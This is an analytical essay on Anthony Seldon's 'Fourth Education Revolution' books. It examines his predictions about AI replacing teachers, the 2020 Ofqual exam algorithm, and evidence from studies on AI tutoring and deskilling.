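# The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered: Anthony Seldon on whether AI will enrich or diminish humanity

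## Anthony Seldon and the 2018 book

In *The Fourth Education Revolution* (2018), the British historian and educator Anthony Seldon and his co-author, Oladimeji Abidoye, argued that artificial intelligence would change schools and universities more than anything since the printing press. The subtitle asked *Will Artificial Intelligence Liberate or Infantilise Humanity?* To infantilise people, in Seldon's sense, is to let machines act and think for them until they lose initiative, judgement and skill. A revised and extended edition, *The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered*, followed in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. It added Timothy Metcalf as a third author and asked instead whether AI would enrich or diminish humanity. Both editions came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could answer pupils' questions and write their essays on request, in November 2022, so much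 of what Seldon wrote was prediction, some of which readers can now check.

Seldon, born in 1953, became known as a political historian for his biographies of successive British prime ministers, which he wrote while working as a teacher and then a headmaster. He ran Brighton College and, from 2006 to 2015, Wellington College, a fee-paying boarding school in Berkshire, where he added happiness lessons to the timetable. He also co-founded the campaign group Action for Happiness. In 2015 he became vice-chancellor, the executive head, of the University of Buckingham, a private university where Abidoye was a student and whose press published the book. He left in September 2020, a few weeks before the second edition came out, according to the introductory note to Seldon's *Why Britain should become the first country in the world to institute higher education for all* (2020).

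### Four revolutions

Seldon began the 2018 book with three earlier revolutions in education. He retold their history in chapter one of *The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered* (2020), which is the source of the quotations about them here.

The first revolution was learning from others, in families and tribes. Seldon cites stone tools from Ethiopia, about 2.5 million years old, which suggest that parents were showing children how to cut flesh and grind bone. The second was the school. After the last Ice Age, farming supported the growth of towns, where people needed written records of taxes and trade. Children couldn't learn to write just by watching their parents, and by about 2500 BC Babylon had "tablet houses" to teach writing. The third revolution brought schooling to the masses. The book credits printing and industrialisation for this, according to *The fourth education revolution*,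 Alex Beard's review for the newspaper *Schools Week*. Seldon calls the result the factory model, in which one teacher teaches a class of the same age the same things at the same pace.

Seldon thinks the fourth revolution has only just begun. It combines AI with very large data sets, virtual reality and augmented reality, which lays computer images over the real world. It is supposed to give each learner a personal teacher, which was always too expensive for mass schooling.

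Seldon's dates are loose. In another account, Nord Anglia Education's *The Fourth Education Revolution*, he puts the first revolution at five million years ago, twice the age of his Ethiopian tools, though this hardly matters for schools. A more serious difficulty is that a historian can identify the first three revolutions in hindsight, while the fourth is a forecast. Seldon admits to "misty patches and hazy outlines", but a page or so later he writes that "barely a single facet" of present education will survive unchanged. He also observes that people from 1600 would recognise today's classrooms. He takes this as a sign that change is overdue, but it could equally mean that classrooms are hard to change. Beard recalls that in 1922 Thomas Edison expected cinema to bring "one hundred per cent efficiency" to learning.

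### The five failures of the factory model

Seldon attacked "factory schools" in a 2010 booklet, before he proposed AI as the remedy. By 2018 he had five criticisms, and in Henley Life's *Why education needs artificial intelligence* he explained how AI would address each one.

Seldon began with social mobility, which he said was declining in Britain, partly because the quality of teaching varies so much from place to place. He proposed giving every child a machine that would read the child's face, hold the child's attention and so provide an "Eton Education" for all. This assumes that Eton's parents pay mostly for instruction, but they also pay for classmates and connections. The science educator Michael Reiss, in *The use of AI in education* (2021), adds that new technology in education tends at first to widen inequality, because money and good broadband are unevenly spread. Seldon and Abidoye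 expected falling prices to solve the problem of access, and that prediction has held up fairly well. A poll of 4,000 young people in England, reported in Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026), found that 87 per cent had used an AI tool, though this doesn't show that social mobility has improved.

Seldon's second charge was that schools teach at a fixed pace. He argued that age is a poor guide to understanding and that software would let each child move on when ready. The University of Buckingham's launch notice, *Fourth Education Revolution sounds the death knell for exams and lecture halls* (2018), raised the prospect of 11-year-olds doing university mathematics. This is the most concrete of the five remedies, because companies were already selling versions of it. Reiss describes how the Chinese firm Squirrel splits middle-school mathematics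 into small "knowledge points" and maps how they depend on one another. Each pupil takes a short diagnostic test. If she gets an early question right, the program treats the related ideas as known and skips ahead. Within ten questions it produces a rough estimate of her gaps, which it revises as she works.

The third was administration, which Seldon called "really crushing" for conscientious teachers and blamed for half of London's teachers leaving within five years. He said machines would take over marking and reports, but teachers have yet to get the relief he promised. *Teacher and leader workload rates remain high* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports a government survey from November 2026 in which teachers in England still worked nearly 50 hours a week on average, and school leaders more than 56. Perhaps the hours would have been longer without AI.

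The lack of personalisation, which Seldon called "homogenisation", overlaps with the fixed pace, since the same software would address both. Seldon also worried about unhappiness. He said that one in three young people approaching 18 reported signs of anxiety, distress or depression, and that schools were not teaching them how to live with themselves or with others. AI, he said, would treat each child as an individual and engage them "like their computer games engage them". That is an odd cure for loneliness or distress. The idea makes more sense as a division of labour, in which the machine instructs and the teacher gains time for the child's wellbeing. Seldon explained it this way to Camilla Swift in *Rise of the machines* (2018), an interview for the *Spectator*.

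Seldon also argued that the factory model is too narrow, because schools develop cognitive ability and neglect most of the eight kinds of intelligence he identified, drawing on the theory of multiple intelligences. He said AI "will provide multiple intelligence learning", but that statement only repeats the goal and doesn't explain how AI would achieve it. Reiss feared that computer-based teaching, which had concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, might narrow the curriculum further.

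### Robots by 2027

Seldon made his best-known prediction before the book. At the British Science Festival in Brighton in September 2017, he said that intelligent machines would take over the core of teaching within ten years. His university announced this under the headline *Robots will replace teachers in the next ten years, Vice-Chancellor reveals* (2017). The NZ Herald used milder wording, reporting that robots would "begin replacing" teachers in that time. By December, the World Economic Forum had turned the ten years into a specific date in *Why robots could replace teachers as soon as 2027* (2017).

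Seldon still expected people to work in schools, so "replace" was stronger than what he described. In Buckingham's version, they would become "overseers" who monitored progress, led non-academic activities and gave pastoral support. In Tes' *machines will replace teachers within 10 years*, they would set up equipment and keep order. But Seldon did expect machines to take over the teacher's inspirational role, the part of the job that many teachers care about most. When asked if he was saying this, he answered, "I'm desperately sad about this, but I'm afraid I am."

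Nicky Morgan, a former education secretary, doubted that a machine could inspire a child when she spoke to Christopher Jackson for *Education* (2019), a magazine feature on Seldon and AI. The journalist Toby Young replied in the same piece that children respond well to computer games and adults to language apps. Reiss recalled from his own years in the classroom that motivating pupils meant knowing when to be firm, when to joke and when to leave the subject for something in a pupil's life. Games show that software can hold attention, but they are weaker evidence that it can make a bored 14-year-old care about simultaneous equations. Seldon's own example favours Morgan's view. Jonathan Smith, the teacher he credits with inspiring him, began by telling the class that he knew no more about Yeats than they did.

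Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London who studies AI in education, rejected the forecast outright. In a remark quoted by Joanne Jacobs in *Will robots replace teachers?* (2018), she said no robot would manage the range of tasks a human teacher performs in a day. By the time the book appeared, Seldon had moved towards her view. A head teacher's blog summary, also called *The Fourth Education Revolution* (2018), quotes page 205, where Seldon and Abidoye deny that eliminating teachers is "either possible or desirable". Seldon told Swift that schools would not need fewer teachers. Yet in a passage of the book quoted in Buckingham's launch notice, he and Abidoye imagine machines both teaching the subject and helping pupils develop as people, and ask "what is there left for the teacher?" They call for new training and a new mindset but leave the question open.

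In December 2026, Seldon's forecast has nine months to run and is plainly failing. Ruth Lucas, in *DfE closer to 6,500 teachers target, but workforce shrinks* (2026), reports that ministers had reached 70 per cent of a target for 6,500 extra teachers, even as England's school workforce shrank for the first time since 2019. State schools had 1,900 fewer teachers than a year earlier, according to The Droitwich Standard's *1,900 Fewer Teachers Despite Government’s 6,500 Recruitment Promise*. That fall doesn't support Seldon's forecast, because the government was trying to hire more teachers, not replace them with software. A US city also paused its plan for a humanoid robot in schools after a public backlash, as Jasmine Norden reports in *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI* (2026). The current debate is more modest, and Whittaker (2026), in *AI needs to fit around how teachers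 work*, frames it as a matter of finding where AI "genuinely helps teachers".

Seldon's 2018 book was more accurate about AI than about schools, and the most telling evidence comes from Seldon himself. In September 2026, he and the venture capitalist Tim Bunting published a report arguing, according to Greensheets, that England still educates "for an AI-less world that no longer exists".

### Hope and warning

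Buckingham's launch notice describes the hopeful side of the 2018 book. Pupils agree a plan for the day with a human tutor and work with a virtual teacher, whose on-screen face ages as they do and who is also available at weekends and in the holidays. Continuous assessment replaces the final exam. Pupils explore the world of *Beowulf* in three dimensions, look after animals and grow some of the school's food. Seldon said that AI would bring the greatest gain in "human fulfilment and happiness the world has seen" if the right decisions were made, but that quality of life would suffer "a catastrophic loss" if they were not.

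The publisher's blurb for *The Fourth Education Revolution* (2018) also presents AI as a possible remedy for unfair schooling and warns that if humanity gets it wrong "there may be no second opportunity". In September 2018, Seldon told Swift that people could end up as "useful idiots for the machines", but also that "we have nothing to be afraid of from AI". A month later, he warned in the University of Buckingham's *UK’s First Institute for Ethical AI in Education Launches at Speakers’ House* (2018) that society was "sleepwalking into the biggest danger that young people have faced". Seldon led the new institute with Luckin and the entrepreneur Priya Lakhani. In December he gave evidence to MPs, recorded in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018).

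These statements can be consistent if the danger lies in neglect and bad design rather than in the technology itself, which is how Seldon usually put it. He told Swift that there was more to fear "from not listening than from listening". But his hopes and his warnings then lead to the same advice, that schools should embrace AI early, whether to improve education or to keep people from becoming passive by teaching them to stay in charge. A reader who suspects that some pupils would be better off with less AI gets little help from this argument.

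### What the reviewers said

Beard liked the book and urged people to read it, but he thought its proposals were out of proportion to the dangers it describes. Seldon and Abidoye describe futures in which machines wipe out or subjugate humanity, or leave it in "jobless anarchy", and then propose school reforms that Beard found "strangely sensible": software that lets pupils work at their own speed, and teachers with more time for them.

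The steps that Seldon called urgent in the launch notice offer a partial answer. He wanted schools to teach every child about AI and to turn passive learners into active ones with a developed free will, because otherwise AI would "outwit them". If the fear is that people will gradually surrender their judgement, school is a sensible place to start. A broader education might also help with lost jobs. It would have no obvious effect on the risk of extinction, and a book that raises that risk should include either a response or an admission that schools cannot supply one.

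"Sensible" also understates how odd some of the proposals are. The blogging head teacher quotes a passage in which pods and open spaces replace separate classrooms and sensors measure each pupil's "physiological and psychological state". Beard had expected something about the "digital totalitarianism" he saw emerging in China. Constant monitoring of children's moods is not so far from that, and Seldon and Abidoye present it as an improvement on what a teacher can notice.

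TeachOnline.ca's *The Fourth Education Revolution*, a short notice on a site run by Canada's distance-learning body Contact North, calls the book a good read but its analysis "sometimes simplistic", and describes the closing recommendations as frameworks for action. The best reply to the criticism is the book's ten-part model, which is much more specific than a general claim that AI will transform schools. Following Richard and Daniel Susskind, who analyse professional work as bundles of tasks, Seldon and Abidoye divide teaching into five jobs, from preparing material to writing final reports, and learning into five activities, from memorising to reflection. They then ask what AI would do to each teaching job. For example, "curation specialists" would work with machines to choose material for particular kinds of pupil, and pupils would get feedback while it was still useful.

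It still says little about how to get there. The head teacher admired the argument but was disappointed that Seldon, who knows British politics so well, had not explained how or when GCSEs and A-levels, the national exams taken at about 16 and 18, would end. ICT in Education's *The Fourth Education Revolution* (2018) praised a "fine balancing act" between opposing views and noted that the index has no entry for parents.

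Reiss agreed that personalisation was likely to be one of AI's main benefits, but thought Seldon too keen on one-to-one instruction for the young. Unlike a doctoral student, a 12-year-old mostly has to learn the same things as the rest of the class, so pupils can learn from one another. Reiss's own experience of tutoring teenagers in mathematics persuaded him that group discussion was vital. He also criticised chapter nine for describing the virtual teacher as being as good as the most gifted human one, "with the added benefit" of understanding each student. He argued that a gifted teacher already has that understanding, and that to count it as an extra is to mistake teaching for the delivery of information.

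## What the 2020 edition changed

On 11 September 2020, the University of Buckingham announced in *Sir Anthony Seldon Reconsiders the Future of Education in Light of COVID-19* that its press had brought the second edition's release forward to 5 October because the pandemic had made the future of education a more pressing subject. Library catalogues list the book as the "COVID edition", and its title page credits Seldon "with Timothy Metcalf and Oladimeji Abidoye".

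The book has ten chapters. It starts with the four revolutions, the purpose of education, the five problems and the nature of intelligence. Chapter five introduces Education 4.0, the book's name for the teaching that the fourth revolution will bring. The remaining chapters cover Education 4.0 around the world, in schools and in universities, along with its opportunities, risks and effects on society. The book ends with recommendations. Only the front matter, the start of the introduction and part of chapter one are open to read online, so a comparison of the editions can't yet cover chapters two to ten or the recommendations.

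### The subtitle and the blurb

The 2020 edition changed the subtitle's wording from "liberate or infantilise" to "enrich or diminish". The new wording is vaguer and covers more than the old, which was about whether people keep their agency. AI could diminish people by making them passive, but also by spying on them, putting them out of work or leaving them lonely.

The change seems to have come late. One bookseller's page for *The Fourth Education Revolution* describes an "updated second edition" and mentions the school closures, but still has the old subtitle and names only Seldon and Abidoye. Another bookseller uses the same description with the new subtitle. The publisher later replaced that description with a longer one, which leaves three to compare: the 2018 description, the early one for the second edition and the final one.

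These are marketing copy, and Seldon may not have written them, but they show what the publisher thought the book was about. Much of the final text comes from the 2018 description, which the ebook service Bookmate still carries. Both call on educators to open their eyes, describe school systems as "excellent, but tailored to the twentieth century", blame mass teaching for failing to end inequity, and warn that educators must shape the future or have no say in it. Some of the edits just widen the market, such as changing "Britain and the US" to "many countries".

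Two of the cuts are more interesting. In 2018 the publisher asked whether teaching might be "better carried out by AI machines", adding "or at least in concert with teachers". That question is gone, which fits Seldon's retreat from his forecast about robot teachers. A calmer line, "we have time – albeit not for long", replaces the warning that there may be "no second opportunity".

The final description of Seldon's book also warns that AI "will not be a panacea", and that if educators are slow it will "start to replace what makes us human", meaning creativity, belief and love. That prospect is darker than infantilisation, because a child can still create, believe and love. Neither warning has a counterpart in 2018 or in the early description of the second edition. That early description already mentioned Covid, so the publisher seems to have added the reference to the pandemic before the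 warnings.

### The argument of the introduction

Seldon opens the introduction much as the publisher opened the 2018 description, by writing that there is "no more important issue facing education" than AI. He leaves out the words "or humanity at large", perhaps because they would have read oddly during a pandemic. He argues that if educators don't shape the technology, global technology companies and governments will shape it in their own interest. He also cites forecasts of how much AI will add to the world economy by 2030, which are 16 trillion dollars from the consultancy PwC and 13 trillion from its rival McKinsey.

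Then he offers a one-paragraph "word of caution". AI had not been the "game-changer" against Covid-19 that its advocates had suggested it might be. One reason was missing data, since there was, for example, no reliable database of everyone's movements. Another was the quality of the algorithms, the sets of rules a computer uses to turn data into an answer. Seldon says they fall short of human intelligence and their quality depends on the people who write them. He cites the "exams fiasco" of summer 2020 as proof.

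Seldon argues that better data, more human algorithms and more powerful computers would fix these weaknesses, but would also make it easier for authoritarian governments to abuse AI and for technology companies to manipulate people. He writes that this danger is the reason for the new subtitle.

Seldon's database example is stronger than he makes it. With a full record of everyone's movements, health officials could have traced infections much faster, but a police state could have used the same record to trace its critics. The data needed to fix AI's weakness would also make abuse possible. Schools would face the same dilemma if they collected detailed data on every child.

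The subtitle follows less closely from this. People lose freedom under an authoritarian government, yet Seldon had just taken out the word "liberate". He also ties the danger to how capable AI becomes and leaves out who controls it and under what laws. A crude system can do a lot of harm if the people running it have enough power, as his own example shows.

Seldon concludes that there is "all the more need" to take AI seriously in education, which he calls "the Cinderella of the AI story". He has a point about neglect. He mentions a popular collection of essays on the future, edited by the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, that covers almost everything except schools and universities. But he would surely have drawn the same conclusion if AI had succeeded against Covid, so the caution changes the tone of the introduction more than its advice.

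### The exam algorithm

The exams fiasco began in March 2020, when the government cancelled that summer's exams in England. Students still needed grades for university, training and work, and there was no good way to provide them. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report by the exams regulator Ofqual, explains how Ofqual tried to do so.

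For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of the students. The grades were generous. Under them, the share of A-level entries receiving an A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Ofqual put more trust in the rankings, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at forecasting their results.

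For larger classes, then, the model used the teachers' rankings and ignored their grades. It started from the school's own record, taking the percentage of its past students in the subject who had reached each grade or better. Call that figure *c*. It then adjusted the figure if this year's students had stronger or weaker earlier results than their predecessors. For A levels, the earlier results were GCSEs. National data gave the percentage that Ofqual would expect to reach the grade in this year's class, *q*, and in the past classes, *p*. The prediction was:

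*c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could trace, using the lower of this year's proportion and the past one. If Ofqual could trace very few students, the adjustment was close to zero and the school's record decided the outcome.

A hypothetical A-level history class has 20 students, at a school where 60 students took the subject over the previous three years. This year's class did exactly as well at GCSE as the earlier ones, so *q* equals *p* and the prediction is the school's past record.

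| Grade | Past students (of 60) | Grades available this year (of 20) | Students who get them, by rank | Grades the teacher submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 9 | 3 | 2–4 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 6 | 5–10 | 7 |
| C | 21 | 7 | 11–17 | 6 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 18–20 | 1 |

The teacher thinks two students deserve an A*. In the past only one student in 20 got one, so the student ranked second drops to an A. Further down, the fifth and sixth fall from A to B, three more from B to C, and two from C to D. Eight of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teacher gave them, and no examiner has looked at any of their work.

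Now suppose the class had done better at GCSE, and national data therefore predicted ten percentage points more students at A or above than in earlier years. If Ofqual could trace everyone's results, the share at A or above would rise from 20 to 30 per cent, or six students, and the fifth and sixth would keep their As. This would be true whichever members of the class had earned the good GCSEs, because Ofqual used earlier results to judge the group and the teacher's ranking to decide who benefited.

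In the real system, Ofqual then made a national adjustment that could change the grades of students close to a grade boundary. It also made an exception for small classes, where a school's past results are too few to predict much. It measured size with the harmonic mean of this year's class and the past total, an average that is closer to the smaller number. For the invented class, this is 30. Above 15, Ofqual used the model alone to set the spread of grades. Below five, it used the teacher's grades, and in between it blended the two.

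The exception was statistically sensible, but it let some students keep their teachers' generous grades while others lost theirs. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that about 8 per cent of A-level entries at independent schools came from small classes, against less than 1 per cent at sixth-form colleges. It also shows that, under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points on 2019 at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, and secondary modern schools, which are not elite, had almost as few downgrades as independent schools. Even so, it's easy to see why a student at a large college felt cheated.

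Across all A-level entries, the model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. In its interim report, Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of results were within one grade of what the teacher had submitted, but a student could miss a university place by one grade.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. The government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* (2020) cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes", and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, apologised for the distress. Students got their teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher. Teachers had graded generously, so the share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, according to Ofqual, compared with 2.4 under the model.

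### What the exams can show about AI

Ofqual's statisticians chose every step of the model, so it was not machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples. The most elaborate part was a table showing how students with given GCSE results had gone on to do at A level. The model left the judgement about individual students to their teachers and didn't try to replicate human intelligence. It is therefore poor evidence for Seldon's claim that algorithms cannot match people, and it has no bearing on whether software can teach.

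It also doesn't quite fit his remark that algorithms are only as good as the people who make them, if he means that Ofqual's staff were careless. They compared several models on past data before choosing one. In a test on the 2019 results, the chosen model came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The problem was the task itself, because the government wanted results to look much like those of earlier years and there was no exam evidence about any individual. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) acknowledged that students had received results "for exams they never took". A neural network with the same instructions and the same gap in its data would have had the same problem, and it would have been harder to explain to parents.

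The lesson for AI in schools is that a system can be fairly accurate across a whole country and still treat a particular student indefensibly. More sophisticated software doesn't help if nobody has collected the relevant evidence.

Seldon could have used the exams fiasco to argue more strongly for replacing final exams with continuous assessment. If schools had already kept records from continuous assessment, Ofqual would have had better evidence than a school's past results. The fiasco supports that proposal better than it supports general scepticism about algorithms. But a running record of everything a pupil does is also the kind of data that he feared companies and governments would misuse.

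### How far the balance moved

Seldon's public statements that autumn were less cautious than his introduction. In the September announcement, the University of Buckingham quoted him as saying that Covid had "considerably accelerated the march" towards AI in education. Two years earlier it had seemed "a vague irrelevance", but now he called it "an utter necessity" for educators to "understand and consider how to introduce" the technology. This is milder than calling AI itself necessary, but it leaves out the question of whether to introduce AI at all, which a teacher who had just watched the exam results collapse might have wanted to ask.

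The pandemic was also weaker evidence for AI than he implied. Schools had moved lessons onto online platforms, but a lesson by video call still has a human teacher. The label "4.0" makes this easy to miss because it groups AI with several other technologies, so the success of one can look like progress for all.

The 2020 edition keeps much of Seldon's earlier confidence about AI. In a passage from chapter five that he also placed at the front of the book, he likens AI in education to the car industry in 1886, when Karl Benz was starting out and nobody knew how far the invention would spread. He says the comparison is flawed "in one respect", because he expects AI to be more transformative. At the launch of the first edition, he had already compared AI to the arrival of the internal combustion engine and said it would change the world "far more subtly and profoundly", according to the University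 of Buckingham's *The fourth education revolution by Anthony Seldon* (2018).

This comparison has the same weakness as his history of the three revolutions. We remember Benz because the car succeeded, and by making the comparison Seldon assumes that AI in education will succeed too. Cars gave people freedom to travel, but they also brought crashes, dirty air and towns that are miserable to walk in. Seldon asks whether AI will enrich or diminish humanity and could have learned a lot from that record, but he uses the car only to show how big the change will be.

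Overall, the book's balance shifted a little. Seldon already worried about technology companies in 2018, but the 2020 edition gives much more prominence to doubts about how well AI works and to its link with authoritarian rule. Alex Beard had looked for something about "digital totalitarianism" in the first edition, and the second at least raises the subject in its opening pages. The main recommendation is still that schools should embrace AI soon and on their own terms.

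In ICT in Education's *Review of The Fourth Education Revolution Reconsidered*, Terry Freedman, a writer on educational technology, called the second edition a comprehensive overview with "plenty of food for thought". He noted that Seldon acknowledges some of the fears about AI, as well as obstacles such as cost and slow-moving government. He also reported Seldon's view that AI had not yet affected teaching tasks and methods, which is in tension with talk of an accelerating march. Freedman still thought Seldon "might be described as a techno-optimist", partly because Seldon raised the loss of jobs and communities without saying whether it mattered.

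## The arguments about autonomy and wellbeing

Seldon's fears and hopes for AI rest on two arguments, which he put to the House of Commons Education Committee on 11 December 2018. One is that AI will make people dependent and passive, and the other is that it will teach academic subjects so quickly that schools will have hours to spare for everything else. Seldon never set out either argument in formal steps, but the premises appear in what he said and wrote between 2018 and 2021.

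### The infantilisation argument

Seldon gave his clearest account of infantilisation in May 2018, at a conference on AI in London. According to Tes' *Mobile phones mean young people 'can no longer read maps'*, he complained that young people had lost the ability to read maps because their phones told them where to go. They still arrived, but without any sense of how one part of a town relates to another. He called this "a parable for what could happen in a thousand other applications". He said people would "mortgage out" their thinking to machines and find life simpler but less worthwhile, because overcoming difficulties often gives life its meaning.

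In December he told the MPs who would gain. Unless schools got on top of AI, it would "infantilise our children", and the big technology companies would make a lot of money while they stripped the heart out of schools, "as Amazon has done to our high streets". Put together, the argument runs:

1. People let machines think for them when this makes life easier.
2. They come to depend on the machines.
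3. People who depend on machines for their thinking lose skill, and then initiative and judgement.
4. Technology companies profit from the dependence, so they won't prevent it.
5. Therefore, unless schools and governments step in, AI will infantilise people.

The experience of almost everyone with a satnav supports the first two premises. The third is much harder to establish, because someone who loses the ability to read a map doesn't necessarily lose her judgement about anything else. Most people today can't shoe a horse or make a shirt either. Seldon's best reply depends on the word "thousand". If people hand over enough separate skills, they may have little left to exercise judgement on, and a satnav already chooses the route as well as saving the effort of finding it. This is plausible, but one example can't support a claim about how many small losses add up.

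The Amazon comparison gives the fourth premise some support. Shoppers went to Amazon because it was convenient, and high streets emptied without anyone needing to want that. But the incentives depend on who pays. A company with a free chatbot gains from frequent use, while a company that sells tutoring to schools has some reason to show that pupils learn, if schools check.

In February 2020, Seldon co-signed the foreword to *Towards a shared Vision of Ethical AI in Education*, in which the Institute for Ethical AI in Education made a more careful version of the argument. The institute warned that learners could come to rely too much on AI and think less independently, and that AI could strengthen persuasive design, such as endlessly scrolling feeds, by predicting which tricks would work best. But it also thought AI could make pupils more independent by giving them better information about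 their own learning.

After that, Seldon said less about dependence for a while. During the school closures of 2020, he named privacy and social division as risks in IE Today's *AI in education filling the void*, but left out dependence, even though many children were doing all their lessons on a screen. That October, the book warned of manipulation by companies. In 2021, in The National's *AI's transformation of global education is only just getting started*, he mentioned only in passing that human autonomy "might be eroded". He returned to stronger language once generative AI was in daily use, describing AI as "infantilising our lives" in *We are educating our children to be redundant in a digital world*.

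### The freed-time argument

Seldon's hopeful argument came with numbers. He told the MPs that state schools give 85 per cent of the day to lessons. With the new technology, lessons would need only 25 to 30 per cent, and pupils would learn the same amount, "but often far more". Children could spend the rest of the day singing, painting, playing sport, starting small businesses or reading to elderly people. The steps are:

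1. Lessons take up about 85 per cent of the school day.
2. AI can teach at least as much in 25 to 30 per cent of it.
3. Schools will give the time they save to the arts, sport, service and relationships.
4. Pupils who do more of these things will live better lives.
5. Therefore AI will improve wellbeing at no cost to academic learning.

In a six-hour day, lessons would fall from 5.1 hours to between 1.5 and 1.8, freeing 3.3 to 3.6 hours. Pupils would have to learn 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast as they do now, which fits the "three times the rate" that Seldon gave the committee. He spoke of having 70 per cent of the day, or 4.2 hours, for other things, but this includes the 0.9 hours that schools already spend outside lessons.

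He didn't need such a bold figure. The same sum works for slower software:

| Speed of learning | Hours of lessons | Hours freed |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 5.1 | 0 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 4.25 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 times | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 2.8 times | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.4 times | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Software that taught only a fifth faster would free 51 minutes a day, enough for daily choir practice. Doubling the speed of teaching would deliver more than two-thirds of what Seldon promised.

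His evidence for tripling it was thin. He referred to schools in California that spend only 30 per cent of their time on academic subjects, but he named none of them and gave no results. He said each child there arrives in the morning to a personal "playlist", which he paraphrased as "You are going to do this and then you will do that."

Seven months earlier Seldon had objected to young people following a satnav's directions without looking up, yet this software would direct their education step by step in much the same way. He did say that it would keep challenging pupils and take an interest in wrong answers, so he wasn't imagining passive children. Still, his two arguments are in tension, because he treats difficulty as a source of meaning but also promises that AI will make learning far more efficient. Reiss warned in 2021 that a naive belief in "efficient" AI could leave pupils without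 a critical attitude to their learning or any ownership of it.

Lucy Powell, a Labour MP on the committee, liked Seldon's vision but doubted the third premise. She feared that "any space that is created just gets filled with more rote learning". Seldon agreed with her about rote learning, saying that a child who can recite a poem may not understand it, and promised to come back to her point. The closest he came was at the end of the session, when he said that the best schools "do both", getting excellent results while also looking after creativity, wellbeing and social skills. He said that he had sent the government a list of 50 state schools that managed this in 2011, and that nothing happened.

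That story supports Powell's argument more than Seldon's. Those 50 schools had made room for both without AI, so slow teaching can't be the main obstacle for the others. Duncan Baldwin of the Association of School and College Leaders, who spoke after Seldon, blamed funding, workload and accountability, meaning the pressure that inspections and league tables put on schools. A head teacher who gains three free hours under the same league tables has good reason to spend them on more maths. Faster software gives schools a choice about how to use the day, but many would choose as Seldon hopes only if governments changed what they reward.

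### What pupils keep when the help stops

Both arguments depend on what pupils can do once they no longer have AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) tested this at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised on their own, some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used a version that gave hints but was told not to reveal the answer. All of them then took a test without AI.

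KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Those with the hint-giving tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test.

The ordinary chatbot's results are good evidence for part of the infantilisation argument. Students relied on it and learned less, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that they were also too optimistic about their own learning. The version that gave hints avoided the harm, which supports Seldon's view that the danger comes largely from how the AI is designed.

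The results are much worse for the freed-time argument. With the tutor, students got more than twice as many practice problems right, a gain nearly as large as the increase in speed Seldon promised, but the advantage disappeared on the test. A school that judged the software by practice scores might have halved its maths lessons and only discovered in the summer exams that its students had learned too little. The title of a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, makes the same distinction between finishing work and learning from it. The think tank FutureEd places the paper in a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that produces learning, though it cautions that a single study doesn't settle the matter.

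Better AI tutors than the ones Bastani's team tried now exist. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tested a model that Google had trained specifically to teach. The trial covered 165 students at five British secondary schools, who got help by text chat on Eedi's maths platform. Expert tutors read each message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before the student saw it. They approved 76.4 per cent of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. Students who had this help did at least as well on every measure of learning as students who chatted with a human tutor.

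This is an encouraging result for anyone who wants to give poorer children the tutoring that richer parents buy. But the companies were testing their own product, and a human was on hand to correct its mistakes. They also compared it with human tutoring by chat rather than with ordinary lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the timetable a school could drop.

The Institute for Ethical AI in Education's 2020 report cites research finding that one-to-one tuition from experienced professionals can add five months' progress in a year. If an AI tutor achieved all of that, a pupil would make 17 months' progress in 12, or learn about 1.4 times as fast. Lessons could then shrink from 5.1 hours a day to 3.6, freeing an hour and a half. Even this rough estimate is generous, because the tuition in that research supplemented classroom teaching rather than replacing it. An extra hour and a half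 of music and sport would be good for most children, but it's less than half of what Seldon told Parliament to expect.

### What experts keep

The Turkish students were learning something new, so they had no skill to lose. Seldon also feared for people who are already experts. He asked the MPs what value there would be in being a surgeon "if all the detailed work is being done far better" by a machine.

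The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of 19 doctors in Poland and 1,443 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the examinations done before their hospitals introduced the software and 22.4 per cent of those done after they had been using it routinely, a fall of about a fifth in the work of trained adults. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not proof, because comparing two periods can't rule out other changes, such as in the patients.

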